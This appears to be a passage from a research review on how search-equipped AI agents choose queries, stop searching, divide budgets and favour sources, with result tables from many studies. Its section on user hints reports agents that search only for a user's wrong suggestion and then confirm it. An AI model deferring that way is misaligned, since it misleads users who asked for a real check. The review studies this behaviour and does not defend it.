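To check whether agents did worse only because a long record distracted them, the researchers also tested each agent with no record and with a neutral record of ten searches. The neutral record had the same structure as the dead-end record and was nearly the same length, but it led neither to the answer nor down the dead end. With no record, all nine models in this comparison changed to the right chain every time. With the neutral record, eight still did, and Qwen3-Next did so in 87% of trials. With the dead-end record, Qwen3-Next's rate fell to 23.5%. The neutral record accounts for 13 points of its 76.5-point drop, and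 the dead end accounts for the other 63.5.

The other models were much less affected. The dead end cost seven of them between 3.6 and 17.4 points, and MiniMax nothing.

Sunk cost may be the wrong name for this. When the researchers described the same failed work as either the agent's own or a previous assistant's, they detected no difference in any model. Other experiments also suggest that models don't defend an investment just because they made it. *Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (Barkett, Long and Kröger, 2025) had OpenAI's o4-mini play a finance executive dividing $20 million between two divisions. It gave a failing division $4.65 million on average if it had chosen that division earlier, and $5.18 million if a predecessor had. Bose found no sunk-cost effect in gpt-oss-120B.

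o4-mini did persist in other circumstances. When two copies of the model discussed the decision as equals, they escalated their commitment in 99.2% of trials, compared with 46.2% when one was in charge and the other only advised. In another version, Barkett and colleagues gave the executive a long history of championing the failing division, along with a divorce, tuition bills and stock options tied to its performance. The model then gave that division 69% of the money. But the stock options gave the executive a financial reason to favour it, so this result isn't clear evidence of a fallacy.

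In the dead-end searches, an agent that stayed on the wrong chain may simply have been following instructions, because the user's message after the inserted record asked it to continue from where it had left off.

In another experiment, the agents did all the work themselves, but the researchers rigged the agents' first five searches to favour the dead end. Qwen3-Next's main problem here was stopping too early. It made a sixth search in only 25 of 200 trials, but changed direction in 24 of those. Eight of the other nine models also changed direction in more than three-quarters of the trials in which they made a sixth search.

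### A wrong hint from the user

In the third experiment, the question sometimes included a hint. A user asking who wrote the Tannerholt Meridian Tables said she thought it was Maren Corvane but wasn't sure, and asked the agent to check. Three documents supported Corvane and three supported the correct author, Dagny Vantiel. A careful reader had a reason to prefer Vantiel, because the documents for Vantiel were first-hand records from the time, while those for Corvane were later attributions.

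The table compares trials with the wrong hint to trials with no hint. Counter-evidence means a document that supports the correct answer. The last column covers only the wrong-hint trials in which the agent opened such a document. Fable 5 is missing because it again returned too many empty responses.

| Model | Fall in accuracy (points) | Fall in retrieving counter-evidence (points) | Fall in opening it (points) | Gave the hinted answer after opening it |
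|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.5 | 55.5 | 55.0 | 12% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.0 | 41.0 | 42.5 | 0% |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.0 | 9.5 | 32.5 | 6% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 21.5 | 0.5 | 7.0 | 45% |
| GLM-5 | 21.2 | 0.0 | 1.5 | 25% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.2 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −1.0 | 0.0 | −1.5 | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | −2.0 | −1.0 | −1.5 | 1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | −2.0 | −2.0 | −0.5 | 0% |

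The two GPT models mostly failed to retrieve the counter-evidence. When they did open it, they seldom or never gave the hinted answer. Qwen3-Next usually had the counter-evidence among its results but didn't open it. GLM-5 and Haiku 4.5 opened it about as often as they did without a hint, but then answered wrongly more often. MiniMax opened it somewhat less often, and often answered wrongly even after opening it. The last three models in the table showed no detectable harm.

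Luna's queries show how a hint can hide evidence. With the hint, 79% of them included the suggested name, compared with 14% without it. The search tool matched keywords, so a query containing "Maren Corvane" returned documents about Maren Corvane. This resembles the trap in Wason's task, because the agent's tests could keep supporting the suggested name without revealing that another answer had better support. A search engine that matched by meaning might have returned both sets of documents, so the tool may be partly responsible.

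The results may also reflect deference to the user. Language models tend to agree with the people they talk to (researchers call this sycophancy), and leading questions can affect them even when they don't search. Kim and Torr (2025), in *Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE*, found that models' factual accuracy changed substantially when a question's wording implied an answer, for example by asking which health risks scientists have proved that MSG causes. In the search experiment, asking the agent to state its own hypothesis before searching had smaller and less consistent effects than a hint from the user. This suggests deference, but not conclusively, because an agent's own guess about an invented person also differs in content from the user's.

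Some deference to users' hints may be reasonable. Correct hints raised accuracy by between 2 points and, for Luna, 30.5 points. Wrong hints lowered Luna's accuracy by 43.5 points, so hints would improve its average accuracy if users were right more than about 59% of the time. But this user had asked for a check. If an agent searches only for her suggestion and then confirms it, she becomes more confident even though the agent hasn't tested whether she was right.

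### Telling agents to look at the other side

An obvious remedy is to tell the agent to consider opposing evidence. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* reports exploratory tests of two such instructions on six models, all given the wrong hint. One instruction told the agent to search for evidence against its leading hypothesis before answering. The other told it to open at least one source supporting each candidate answer it had seen.

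| Model | Seek opposing evidence: change in opening it | Seek opposing evidence: change in accuracy | Read both sides: change in opening it | Read both sides: change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | +34.0 | +30.0 | +20.0 | +16.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +39.5 | +40.0 | +21.0 | +21.0 |
| Qwen3-Next | +22.5 | +23.0 | +4.0 | +1.5 |
| GLM-5 | +1.5 | +30.1 | +0.5 | +11.2 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | +7.0 | −10.5 | +4.0 | −12.5 |
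| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +0.5 | −1.0 | −1.0 | −2.0 |

Telling agents to seek opposing evidence helped four models more than telling them to read both sides. The wording of the instructions may explain part of the difference. The both-sides instruction asked agents to read a source for every candidate they had seen, so an agent that had seen only documents about Maren Corvane could comply by opening one of them, without looking for another name. Searching for evidence against Corvane at least requires a new query, and the instruction to do so restored nearly all the accuracy GPT-5.6 Sol had lost.

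An agent that reads both sides still has to judge them. If it opens one document supporting each author, the user's hint may decide its answer unless the agent notices that only one of the documents is a first-hand record. When instructed to seek counter-evidence, MiniMax opened more of it but became less accurate, and the study doesn't establish why.

GLM-5's 30-point gain in accuracy is the hardest result to explain. The model was already opening the counter-evidence nearly every time the search returned it, so telling it to search for more should have helped little. Perhaps being told to look for reasons against the hint led it to give more weight to the documents it was already reading.

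## Dividing a budget and knowing when to stop

Suppose an agent searches a travel site for complaints about noise at one of the Lisbon hotels and gets a page about car hire. This may be bad luck, and different wording may work. But if five queries in a row return irrelevant pages, the site's search is probably broken, and the agent should try another source or answer from what it already knows.

To put numbers on this, suppose that one site in five has a broken search that never returns anything useful, and that a working search returns something useless half the time. After k useless results in a row,

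P(broken) = 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5ᵏ)

This is 33% after one useless result, 67% after three and 89% after five. If sources can also break and recover, the agent should count only the useless results since the last useful one.

Agents doing long research seem slow to move on when their searches stop finding much. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026) compared six agents on difficult questions. Useful evidence often appeared early, followed by many searches that found little. The best agents sent far fewer redundant queries. *When Deep Research Agents Stagnate* (2026) found a similar plateau in seven deep-research agents, which kept returning to relevant documents they had already seen.

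These records don't explain why the agents continued. The agents may have misjudged the results, or judged them correctly but expected the next search to go better. They may also have recognized that they should stop and searched anyway.

### Five useless results in a row

Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, separated these explanations. Each question they gave an agent needed two facts and came with a library of ten paragraphs, two of which contained those facts. The agent had a budget of eight actions, including its final answer. To make the library fail, the researchers replaced its results with paragraphs from other questions' libraries.

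In the six conditions, the library worked throughout, failed throughout, recovered after one, two or three failures, or began to fail at the third result. An agent would therefore do badly in some conditions if it either always left at the first useless result or never left.

After each result, the researchers copied the conversation and asked the copy whether the result had been useful. They discarded the copy afterward so the question couldn't influence the agent. For three smaller models, they also asked further copies how likely the agent was to succeed if it continued, and how likely if it answered immediately. They could then compare the agent's judgments and beliefs with what it did.

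It is harder to tell what made an agent stop. Suppose an agent always answers on its sixth action. If the library fails from the start, the agent will have seen five useless results by then, and it will look as though it counted them. Zhang and colleagues therefore compare decisions made at the same step:

contrast = P(answers, if it judged every result useless) − P(answers, if it judged the latest result useless but an earlier one useful)

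An agent that stops at a preset point regardless of its results scores zero, and one that stops because of a run of useless results scores above zero. A negative score is ambiguous because an agent may sensibly answer after finding something useful, so the researchers also fitted a statistical model that accounts for earlier useful results. In the three smaller models, each further useless result lowered the chance of answering by one or two percentage points, when it should have raised that chance.

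Where the researchers recorded the models' judgments, the models called a failing library's results useless 97% to 100% of the time. Most models also recognised the right paragraphs when they first found them. But after five useless results in a row, five of the seven agents answered at most 7% of questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached that point on 284 questions and answered one. When the researchers made it answer, it got 114 right using knowledge from its training.

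Mistaken beliefs don't explain this either. Only one of the three smaller models overestimated its chances if it continued. Llama-3.1-8B answered at only 32 of the 595 points where answering was the better choice by its own estimates.

The agents' instructions left out the limit of eight actions and the rule that a missing answer counted as wrong, so the agents may have assumed that searching had no downside.

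### Telling an agent to stop, and making it stop

Zhang and colleagues then gave the agents this information. In a separate test, the surrounding software removed every action except answering once a model had judged five results in a row useless. Success in the table is averaged over the six conditions.

| What the researchers added | Llama-3.1-8B: success | Llama-3.1-8B: contrast | Qwen3-32B: success | Qwen3-32B: contrast |
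|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 26.3% | −0.02 | 50.9% | −0.07 |
| Permission to answer from memory | 26.9% | −0.19 | 51.7% | +0.01 |
| Permission, budget and countdown | 31.2% | −0.10 | 58.1% | 0.00 |
| The same, with a price per search | 31.7% | −0.17 | 57.5% | +0.09 |
| Permission and the five-result rule in words | 26.7% | +0.09 | 52.6% | +0.08 |
| Five-result rule, enforced | 32.8% | +0.37 | 57.2% | +0.33 |

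The high contrast in the last row is inevitable because the software makes the model stop. The success rates are more informative, and they show that stating the budget worked about as well as enforcing the rule. The two approaches differed when the researchers doubled the budget to sixteen actions. When told their budget, the three smaller models typically answered at the sixteenth action instead of the eighth. They searched a failing library roughly twice as often and gained nothing. Under the enforced rule, the typical stopping point didn't change.

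A penalty for searching had a stronger effect on Claude Haiku 4.5. On 200 questions, telling it that it would lose 0.05 points per search raised its success rate by 14.5 percentage points over its unaided rate, and to 5 percentage points above its rate under the enforced rule. The model answered more readily, including on 98.5% of the questions where the library failed throughout, but it still wasn't responding to the run of useless results. For questions like these, the penalty is a better choice than the rule, but that might change if the model already knew fewer of the answers.

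*Calibrate-Then-Act* studies the same choice in a simpler game. One of several boxes contains a prize worth 1. The agent can check a box, which multiplies its eventual reward by a discount γ, or commit to a box and finish. If its confidence in one box exceeds γ, it should commit, because checking first would earn at most γ. Otherwise, the paper recommends checking the most probable box, but this isn't always best. Suppose one box has a 50% chance of holding the prize, fifty others have 1% each, and γ is 0.6. Committing immediately earns 0.5 on average, while checking first earns about 0.31. The paper reports that even small models can reason about the trade-off in this game but struggle to do so in more realistic tasks.

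Claude Sonnet 5 was a partial exception among Zhang and colleagues' agents. Without help, it answered 69 of 100 questions when the library failed throughout, and it based its decisions to stop partly on the evidence. But it used up its budget on 29 of the 65 questions where the enforced rule took effect in a separate run. Enforcing the rule raised the model's success with a failing library from 40% to 51%. The average gain across all six conditions was about two percentage points, too small to distinguish from chance with 100 questions.

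Extended reasoning made Qwen3-32B stop sooner, but not more selectively. When the library failed throughout, it answered from memory on 97% of questions. But it also gave up before seeing a real result on 47% of questions when the library would have recovered after two failures.

An enforced rule also has to suit the source. The researchers chose the limit of five results using practice questions, in a setting where libraries recovered after at most three failures. In a further test where recovery took five failures, the rule lowered Qwen3-8B's success by 21 points and Qwen3-32B's by 14. The rule may also work without the model's judgment, since a crude program that checked how many of the question's words appeared in the result worked about as well.

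That program's task was easy because most of the failed results were about unrelated subjects. When the paragraphs were misleading but on the right topic, the four open models called 84% to 97% of them useless. After judging five in a row useless, the models answered 2% to 23% of the questions.

### Sixty measurements

In these tests, searching a broken library again was a waste. But repeating a check can be worthwhile when results vary by chance. If one review praises a hotel for being quiet, the hotel may usually be quiet, or the guest may have stayed on a quiet night. A second review helps the agent tell which, but the agent could have used that time to look at another hotel.

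In *Explore or Confirm?*, Karim and Keon (2026) built a simulated laboratory called Wellocate to study this choice. An agent has 60 measurements, in 15 rounds of four, to find the best of 160,000 candidates. Each candidate is a string of four letters, like a protein that varies at four positions. Only 7% of candidates work, and the simulation rejects requests to measure the rest. About 15% of valid requests fail at random. The other valid requests return the candidate's true value with a random error of about 7%. At the end, the agent names one candidate and is scored on that candidate's true value.

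The agent can fall short of the best score in two ways. It may never measure the best candidates, or it may measure a good one and choose another:

total loss = (best available − best measured) + (best measured − final pick)

Karim and Keon call these parts exploration loss and selection loss. The table shows results on a computer-generated set of candidates, where the best is worth 8.76 and the agent starts from one worth 6.87.

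| | Measurements spent on re-tests | Final pick | Exploration loss | Selection loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94% | 7.70 | 1.04 | 0.02 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 91% | 7.76 | 0.94 | 0.06 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 75% | 7.62 | 1.02 | 0.12 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 44% | 7.67 | 0.93 | 0.16 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | 7.69 | 0.70 | 0.38 |
| Guessing rule | 24% | 7.87 | 0.67 | 0.23 |

The final picks are nearly the same, but the models lost points in different ways. The three models that re-tested most chose well among the few candidates they had measured. Gemini 3.1 Pro searched about as widely as the guessing rule, then often chose a candidate because of a single lucky reading. In 78% of its runs, it had measured its final pick only once.

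The guessing rule is a short program that re-tests its best candidate once per round and uses the other three measurements to try candidates one letter away. Karim and Keon chose one re-test per round after the models had run, because that setting gave the best average result. The models got no such tuning. With no re-tests, the rule scores 7.71, about the same as the models, so their disadvantage on this set depends heavily on how the rule was tuned. A more sophisticated program, which uses its measurements to estimate how much each letter contributes, scored 7.93. It is a more reliable comparison because the number of re-tests per round made almost no difference to its result.

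The evidence against heavy re-testing is much stronger on GB1, a set of real protein measurements with scrambled names. The best candidates there differ by more than the measurement error, so the guessing rule does best with no deliberate re-tests, scoring 6.09. Gemini 2.5 Flash tried an average of 3.9 different candidates per run of 60 measurements and scored 1.12. DeepSeek V3.1 tried an average of 2.4 and scored 0.84. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 6.36, so not every model allocates its measurements poorly, though its lead over the rule is uncertain.

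Noise doesn't fully explain the re-testing. When Karim and Keon made every reading exact without telling the models, the three that re-tested heavily still used half to nearly all of their measurements for repeats. In a separate one-round test where they were told the readings were exact, 24% to 56% of their choices were repeats.

The researchers then gave these three models different kinds of help. A table summarising their readings and an explanation of how the candidates' values worked each changed the share of re-tests by less than five percentage points. A list of ten untried candidates, ranked by a simple program, cut it by 18 to 31 percentage points. On GB1, the list also raised the value of the final picks of Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 by more than three units. On the generated set, the value of their final picks barely changed, because they found better candidates but chose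 less well among them.

Karim and Keon conclude that the models had run short of candidates worth trying. But the list also ranked the candidates, which spared the models some of the searching. Avoiding rejected orders can't be the main reason for the re-testing, because the three models still spent at least 75% of their measurements on re-tests when rejections carried no penalty.

Gemini 3.1 Pro needed to check its candidates more, but adding checks at the end helped only a little. Karim and Keon replayed its runs and used the last four measurements to re-test its three leading candidates, which recovered about 23% of its selection loss. By then it had dozens of candidates with only one reading each, and four measurements could re-test only a few of them.

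In both studies, giving agents a clearer summary of evidence they already had did little to change their behavior. The summary table hardly affected re-testing in Wellocate. Zhang and colleagues showed three smaller models a running count of their useless results, but the models didn't stop in response. Changing the available actions worked better, whether by adding new candidates or by removing the option to search.

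The underlying problems were different, though. The heavy re-testers seem to have lacked alternatives, but that can't fully explain why agents stay with a broken source. When Zhang and colleagues added a working backup search, the two Qwen3 models usually switched to it after the first useless result, but Llama-3.1-8B had switched on only 17% of questions by its fourth action. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the opposite problem, so a rule that made it move on sooner would not help.

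### When some sources cost more

A budget is harder to divide when sources have different prices. A free forum may answer a question about a hotel, while a medical question may need a paid textbook. *When Knowledge Is Not Free* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) simulated this by pricing website passages at 0, 1 or 4, according to how hard the site was to access. At each step, an agent could buy one passage at a chosen price or answer the question. The table shows what happened when the agent's budget per question rose from 20 to 30, with scores out of 100.

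| Model and questions | Spent, budget 20 | Spent, budget 30 | Score, budget 20 | Score, budget 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, general | 0.50 | 1.06 | 49.9 | 45.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, medical | 5.08 | 4.72 | 68.0 | 69.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, general | 13.47 | 15.54 | 46.8 | 42.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, medical | 18.39 | 27.01 | 60.0 | 56.0 |

Qwen3-8B left most of its budget unused. Llama-3.1-8B used most of any budget it was given, much as the smaller models in the failing-library experiment used every action up to a stated deadline. Each score comes from only 100 questions and has a margin of error of around nine points, so the apparent falls in quality may be due to chance.

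The same caution applies to Wu and colleagues' finding that larger budgets don't reliably help. They tested five fixed formulas for choosing passages on five sets of questions, with two models. Only 10 of the 50 combinations did best at the largest of the seven budgets, and about seven would do so by chance if the budget made no difference. This suggests that the extra money helped little. But the prices were artificial, and the researchers set them at random for about 27% of the passages because labelling every small website was impractical, so a higher price for those passages didn't indicate better quality.

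Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scores Are Not Decisions*, consider an agent deciding how many tools to acquire before it starts a task. They prove that rules based only on relevance scores are suboptimal when costs differ, because a slightly less relevant tool may be much cheaper. They instead train a small program outside the language model, using the difference in payoff between stopping immediately and continuing in the best way. Mistakes count for more in training when this difference is large.

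### Do models forage?

*PatchScout* (2026) builds a version of the marginal value rule into an agent that collects web pages on a theme. The agent estimates how likely each unopened link is to lead to a relevant page, then calculates the expected yield of its next few steps. If that is below the average yield of the areas it has already explored, it moves to a new part of the web. For example, if earlier areas yielded four relevant pages in ten steps, it leaves when it expects the next steps to yield only three in ten. The rule requires an estimate of the average yield of the agent's surroundings, which the agent bases on past areas, though these may be a poor guide to what remains.

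This shows that a designer can impose a foraging rule, but not that models follow one naturally. In *Signatures of Semantic Search in the Activations of Large Language Models*, Leckie, Todd and Foster (2026) looked for a natural foraging rule in a different kind of search, in which a model names as many animals as it can. People given this task usually name several animals of one kind, such as sea animals, then switch to another kind, and language models do too.

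Leckie and colleagues tested five small models. In four of them, they could use the numbers inside the model as it worked to estimate which words it was closest to producing. Among the top 25 words, they counted the animals from the current category that the model had not yet named. The fewer there were, the more likely the model was to switch categories, much as a forager leaves a bush when few berries remain. By changing the internal numbers of one model, Gemma-2-9B, they could also raise its switching rate from 29% to 70% or lower it to 7%.

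The models therefore respond to a category running out, but the study doesn't show that they leave at the best moment, which would require comparing the current category's yield with the average elsewhere. Leckie and colleagues also say it is unclear whether the pattern extends to other searches. Naming animals involves no delay, no price and no unreliable source. The apple-gathering task in *World Models Unlock Optimal Foraging Strategies in Reinforcement Learning Agents* was a closer test of the marginal value rule, and the agents stayed too long, but they weren't language models.

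An agent can also search in a regular pattern because it learned the pattern in training, rather than because it weighed what remains. In *Align While Search*, Bae, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained a language-model agent on expert searches for household objects, then tested it in similar homes with the objects in different places. In 84.5% of its searches, it visited rooms in an order it had learned in training. They also built an agent that keeps a probability for each possible location, updates the probabilities after every look, and next checks wherever it expects to gain the most information. Information gain suits this task because the agent only needs to know where the object is. The second agent found objects more often than other methods that needed no extra training, and used a fifth to a half as many tokens.

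## Which sources agents favour

Once an agent has stopped searching, it has to choose among the items it has found. It has a source preference if it tends to select items from some sources over equally good items from others. To detect this preference, a researcher has to compare equally good items at the same position in the search results. Otherwise, a difference in selection rates could have another cause. If an agent recommends 40% of the hotels it sees on Booking.com and 20% of those it sees on Expedia, the Booking.com hotels may have suited the travellers better, or the search engine may have put them nearer the top of the list.

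### Comparing like with like

*Source Preference in the Wild* examines which sources agents favour across 12 models and 4,822 requests, of which 1,500 were for products, 786 for accommodation and 2,536 for research papers. The agents searched the live web and could select as many results as they judged suitable.

A separate language model then judged which of the user's requirements each result met. It was given the titles and snippets but not the web addresses or site names. Its judgments matched those of human judges 85% to 89% of the time, about as often as the human judges agreed with each other. Two results form a matched pair if they come from different sites and meet exactly the same requirements.

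To control for position, the researchers showed the agent each list repeatedly, moving every entry along one place each time, until each entry had appeared in every position. They could then compare, for example, how the agent treated a Booking.com hotel and a matching Expedia hotel when each was in third place. If the agent selected only one of the two, that hotel's site won. If it selected both or neither, the sites tied.

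A simple average of wins would flatter a site that mostly met weak rivals. The researchers instead used a Bradley–Terry model, a relative of the formulas that rate chess players, with an extension for ties. Each site s has a rating βₛ, and when sites s and t meet, the possible outcomes have probabilities proportional to

- exp(βₛ) for a win by s
- exp(βₜ) for a win by t
- ν × exp((βₛ + βₜ) / 2) for a tie

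where ν sets how common ties are. The average site has a rating of 0, and a site's preference score is its chance of beating the average site minus its chance of losing. If ν were 4, a site with a rating of 1 would win 26.4% of the time and lose 9.7%, for a score of 16.7 percentage points.

| Source | Lowest score of any model | Highest score of any model |
|---|---|---|
| Walmart | +11 | +25 |
| Amazon | −6 | +27 |
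| eBay | −18 | +23 |
| Booking.com | +6 | +21 |
| Expedia | −21 | −3 |
| Facebook (accommodation) | −52 | −19 |
| arXiv, a repository of research papers | +16 | +34 |
| Medium, a blogging site | −26 | −5 |

The paper calls a site preferred or dispreferred when its rating differs from average by more than chance would explain, and neutral otherwise. Every model had preferred and dispreferred sites in all three domains, and the models largely agreed on them. Among the 12 most common sites, only Amazon and eBay were preferred by some models and dispreferred by another, GPT-5.4-nano.

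The matching misses some differences between items. The researchers told the model that extracted requirements from hotel requests to drop anything subjective, such as "quiet". The Lisbon traveller's main concern would therefore not have counted, and two hotels could match even if only one snippet mentioned a peaceful street. The matching also doesn't account for whether a page offers anything for sale. Of the 20 most common sites in the shopping searches, most models avoided six: YouTube, Facebook, Pinterest, Reddit, Instagram and Yahoo. A Pinterest post may describe exactly the right shirt but give the user no way to buy it.

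### When the preferred site has the worse item

The researchers also paired items that met the same requirements except for one, which only the better item met. They counted the cases in which the agent selected exactly one of the two. When the worse item came from a preferred site and the better one from a dispreferred site, the agent chose the worse item 68% of the time, taking the median across models and domains. It did so 2% of the time with the sites swapped, and 19% of the time when both sites were neutral.

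In every domain, avoiding dispreferred sites led most models to choose worse items more often than favouring preferred sites did. These models were more likely to choose a worse item from a neutral site over a better one from a dispreferred site than to choose a worse item from a preferred site over a better one from a neutral site.

These figures don't show that the site's name caused the choice. The ratings and the 68% come from the same runs, so a site whose items were better in ways the requirements didn't cover would have received a high rating and also won these comparisons. To isolate the name's effect, the researchers had to change only the name.

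### Hiding and swapping the name

In one experiment, researchers removed the web addresses from the results and replaced the site names in the text with "the website". Restoring both raised the scores of preferred sites by 5.8 points on average and lowered those of disfavoured sites by 5.9. The address alone produced more than 80% of the change in nine of the eleven models tested. Among the most common sites, the median scores were +15 for preferred sites and −18 for disfavoured ones. These larger scores come from a different set of sites, but they suggest that names and addresses explain only part of the preference.

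In the other experiment, an agent chose between two matched items, one from a preferred site and one from a less preferred site. The researchers swapped the two addresses and reversed the order, so that every item appeared with each address in each position. In every domain, every model chose the same item more often when it had the preferred address. The advantage was 19 to 65 percentage points in shopping, 9 to 21 in scholarly search, and 2 to 24 in accommodation, where three models' results could have been due to chance. Llama-4-Maverick showed the largest advantage, choosing the shopping item with the preferred address 82% of the time.

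This is a stricter test of whether the name matters, but it is also where the name is most likely to matter. The agent had to pick one of two items that met the same requirements, so even a weak preference could decide the choice.

### A shortcut learned in training

Models may prefer certain sites because those sites have tended to offer better items. Among the 20 sites each model saw most often, a site's preference score correlated with the share of requirements its items met, at 0.78 in shopping, 0.60 in accommodation and 0.68 in scholarly search. A model that saw this pattern in training could learn to rely on a site's address instead of checking the item.

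To test whether training can have this effect, the researchers invented shops with names such as Kelto and Varnis. They trained three small models on 5,000 pairs of products, always rewarding the choice of the better product. In one version, Kelto or another target shop sold the better product in 80% of pairs. After this training, the models chose the target shop 70% to 75% of the time when the two products were equally good. They chose it 25% to 29% of the time if it had sold the better product in only 20% of training pairs, and close to 50% of the time if the split had been even.

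Training on an even split also reduced an existing preference for Amazon. Before training, the models chose Amazon over eBay, Etsy and AliExpress in 54% to 63% of equal pairs. After training in which Amazon had the better product half the time, they chose it in 50% to 52%. These results show that training can create or remove a source preference, but not that commercial models acquired theirs this way.

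*Political Bias Prediction Models Focus on Source Cues, Not Semantics* (Chun, Choi and Kwon, 2025) found a similar shortcut in programs trained to judge the political slant of news articles. The programs had learned to recognise the publisher, although nobody had trained them to.

### Guessing a missing price

*Source Preference in the Wild* proposes a second cause of source preference, which is that the agent fills gaps in the evidence with what it assumes about the site. In one example, a user asked for a *Star Wars* shirt under $50, and neither of the two results gave a price. The agent chose the Walmart result over the eBay one, reasoning that Walmart's typical prices made its shirt more likely to be under the limit.

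The researchers tried three changes. They added the same acceptable price to both products, told the agent that a site's address had no relation to the price, or told it that the less preferred site was usually cheap. The table shows how often each model chose the product from the preferred site.

| Model | No change | Same price added | Told the address is irrelevant | Told the other shop is cheap |
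|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 68.8% | 64.9% | 67.7% | 51.7% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 95.7% | 88.6% | 96.7% | 83.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.9% | 66.2% | 83.3% | 76.5% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 96.4% | 93.6% | 97.7% | 73.9% |
| Tulu-3-8B | 87.6% | 59.3% | 87.5% | 75.8% |

Supplying the price helped every model, but Qwen3.5-27B still chose the preferred site about 94% of the time, so the missing price can explain little of its preference. Telling the agent to disregard the address had almost no effect. Telling it that the other shop was cheap worked better, but this replaced one assumption with another that might be false. The developer would also have to know in advance which shop the model is biased against.

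### News outlets

An agent's preferences among news outlets can affect which political arguments its user reads. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which twelve models from 2024 and 2025 chose among three articles about the same event, one each from a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning outlet. The researchers varied the order of the articles and used 3,855 events from AllSides, a website that rates the political leanings of American news outlets.

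Most of the larger models favoured left-leaning and centrist outlets. Swapping the outlets' names between articles shifted the models' choices with the names, so they chose right-leaning articles more often under the name of a left-leaning or centrist outlet. Smaller models often had weak preferences. Telling the models not to favour any outlet had little effect and sometimes strengthened the lean.

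Dai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Media Source Matters More Than Content*, measured citations instead of a single choice. They built 1,340 questions, each with a left-leaning and a right-leaning article about the same event, and had five models answer using both articles. Their index is

(citations of the left article − citations of the right article) / all citations

The share of citations that went to left-leaning articles ranged from 52.5% for Qwen2.5-7B to 55.3% for Qwen2.5-14B, with GPT-4o at 54.6%. Further experiments traced the lean to the outlets' names. The models were almost perfect at identifying an outlet's leaning from its name but poor at identifying an article's leaning from its text.

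The lean is much smaller here than in some of the shopping results, perhaps because a model that may cite both articles doesn't have to reject either. Dai and colleagues also found that a simple instruction to avoid bias made the lean worse. More elaborate instructions may do better. *Measuring and Mitigating Media Outlet Name Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) reports reducing the effect of outlet names with a program that automatically searches for better wording.

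An older test shows that models can favour some sources even when they are given no articles. Proma, Pate and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Analysis of LLMs for Countering Misinformation*, asked three chatbot models to support or refute political claims using ten named outlets, with no search tool. The models appear to have invented most of the headlines they produced. The GPT and Claude models clearly favoured left-leaning outlets, but Gemini 1.5 Flash named none of the ten in 99.4% of its answers. The list contained four left-leaning outlets and three right-leaning ones, which would produce a slight left lean even if the models chose at random.

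### When sources contradict each other

An agent has to decide which source to believe when a government registry gives one date of birth for a person and a social media account gives another. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested 13 open models on 7,440 such conflicts about invented people, places and products. The sources were also invented, so the models could judge them only by type.

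For each conflict, the researchers measured how likely the model was to give answer A when neither answer had a source, and again when both did:

source preference = P(A | conflict with sources) − P(A | same conflict without sources)

Overall, the models ranked government agencies first and newspapers second, ahead of private individuals and social media users. Eleven of the 13 models preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual. All the models gave more weight to newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers. The ranking barely changed when the models could reply that the question had no answer. Most models rarely chose that reply, though it is often justified when two sources simply contradict each other.

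Repetition could reverse an agent's ranking of sources. Suppose that a registry is right 90% of the time and a social media account 70% of the time, and that only two answers are possible. If they disagree, the registry's answer has a 79% chance of being correct. A second account that independently supports the first lowers this to 62%, and a third lowers it to 41%. But if the first account just repeats its answer, the chance should stay at 79%.

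Schuster and colleagues presented each claim as a table of facts. When two social media users each supplied a table that contradicted the government's, the models' preference shifted towards the users' version by 34 percentage points on average. When one user's table appeared twice, it shifted by 30 points, but when a single table carried both users' names, it shifted by only 6. The models therefore responded mostly to the repetition of the text rather than to the number of people who vouched for it.

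Warning the models that repetition should not influence them helped, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. Schuster and colleagues had more success when they trained one small model to give the same answer whether or not a table was repeated, and also told it to consider credibility. In conflicts between a government source and an unnamed one, this cut the effect of repetition from 45.9 points to 9.6, but also reduced the model's preference for the government source from 29.6 points to 21.5. The models answered without reasoning step by step, so an agent that compares its sources before answering might do better.

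Asking a model which sources it trusts is a poor substitute for these tests. Schuster and colleagues compared models' stated judgements with their behaviour in 195 cases, and in 38 of them the stated and observed preferences were both clear but opposite.

### What AI search engines cite

In everyday use, the model can choose only from what the search engine returns. *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) compared six AI search engines with Google and Bing on 55,936 queries. The AI engines cited an average of 4.3 pages per answer, while the first page of traditional results listed 10.3. Of all the sites that appeared, 38% came up in both kinds of search and 37% only in the AI engines. When both kinds returned the same site, it was most often the one that Google or Bing had ranked first.

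Whether AI engines cite less popular sites than traditional search engines depends on which engines are compared. By median traffic rank, ChatGPT cited slightly more popular sites than Google, and Google's AI Mode and Perplexity cited more popular sites than Bing. These results only partly fit the claim by Zhang and colleagues that every AI engine except ChatGPT tended to cite less popular sites than the traditional engines did.

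The sites returned by all eight engines leaned left on average, according to ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that assesses news sources. Since the eight include the traditional search engines Google and Bing, language models can't be the only cause. Among the AI engines, Gemini cited sites rated far left in 6.4% of cases, and Grok was the least neutral when the researchers averaged the ratings within each answer.

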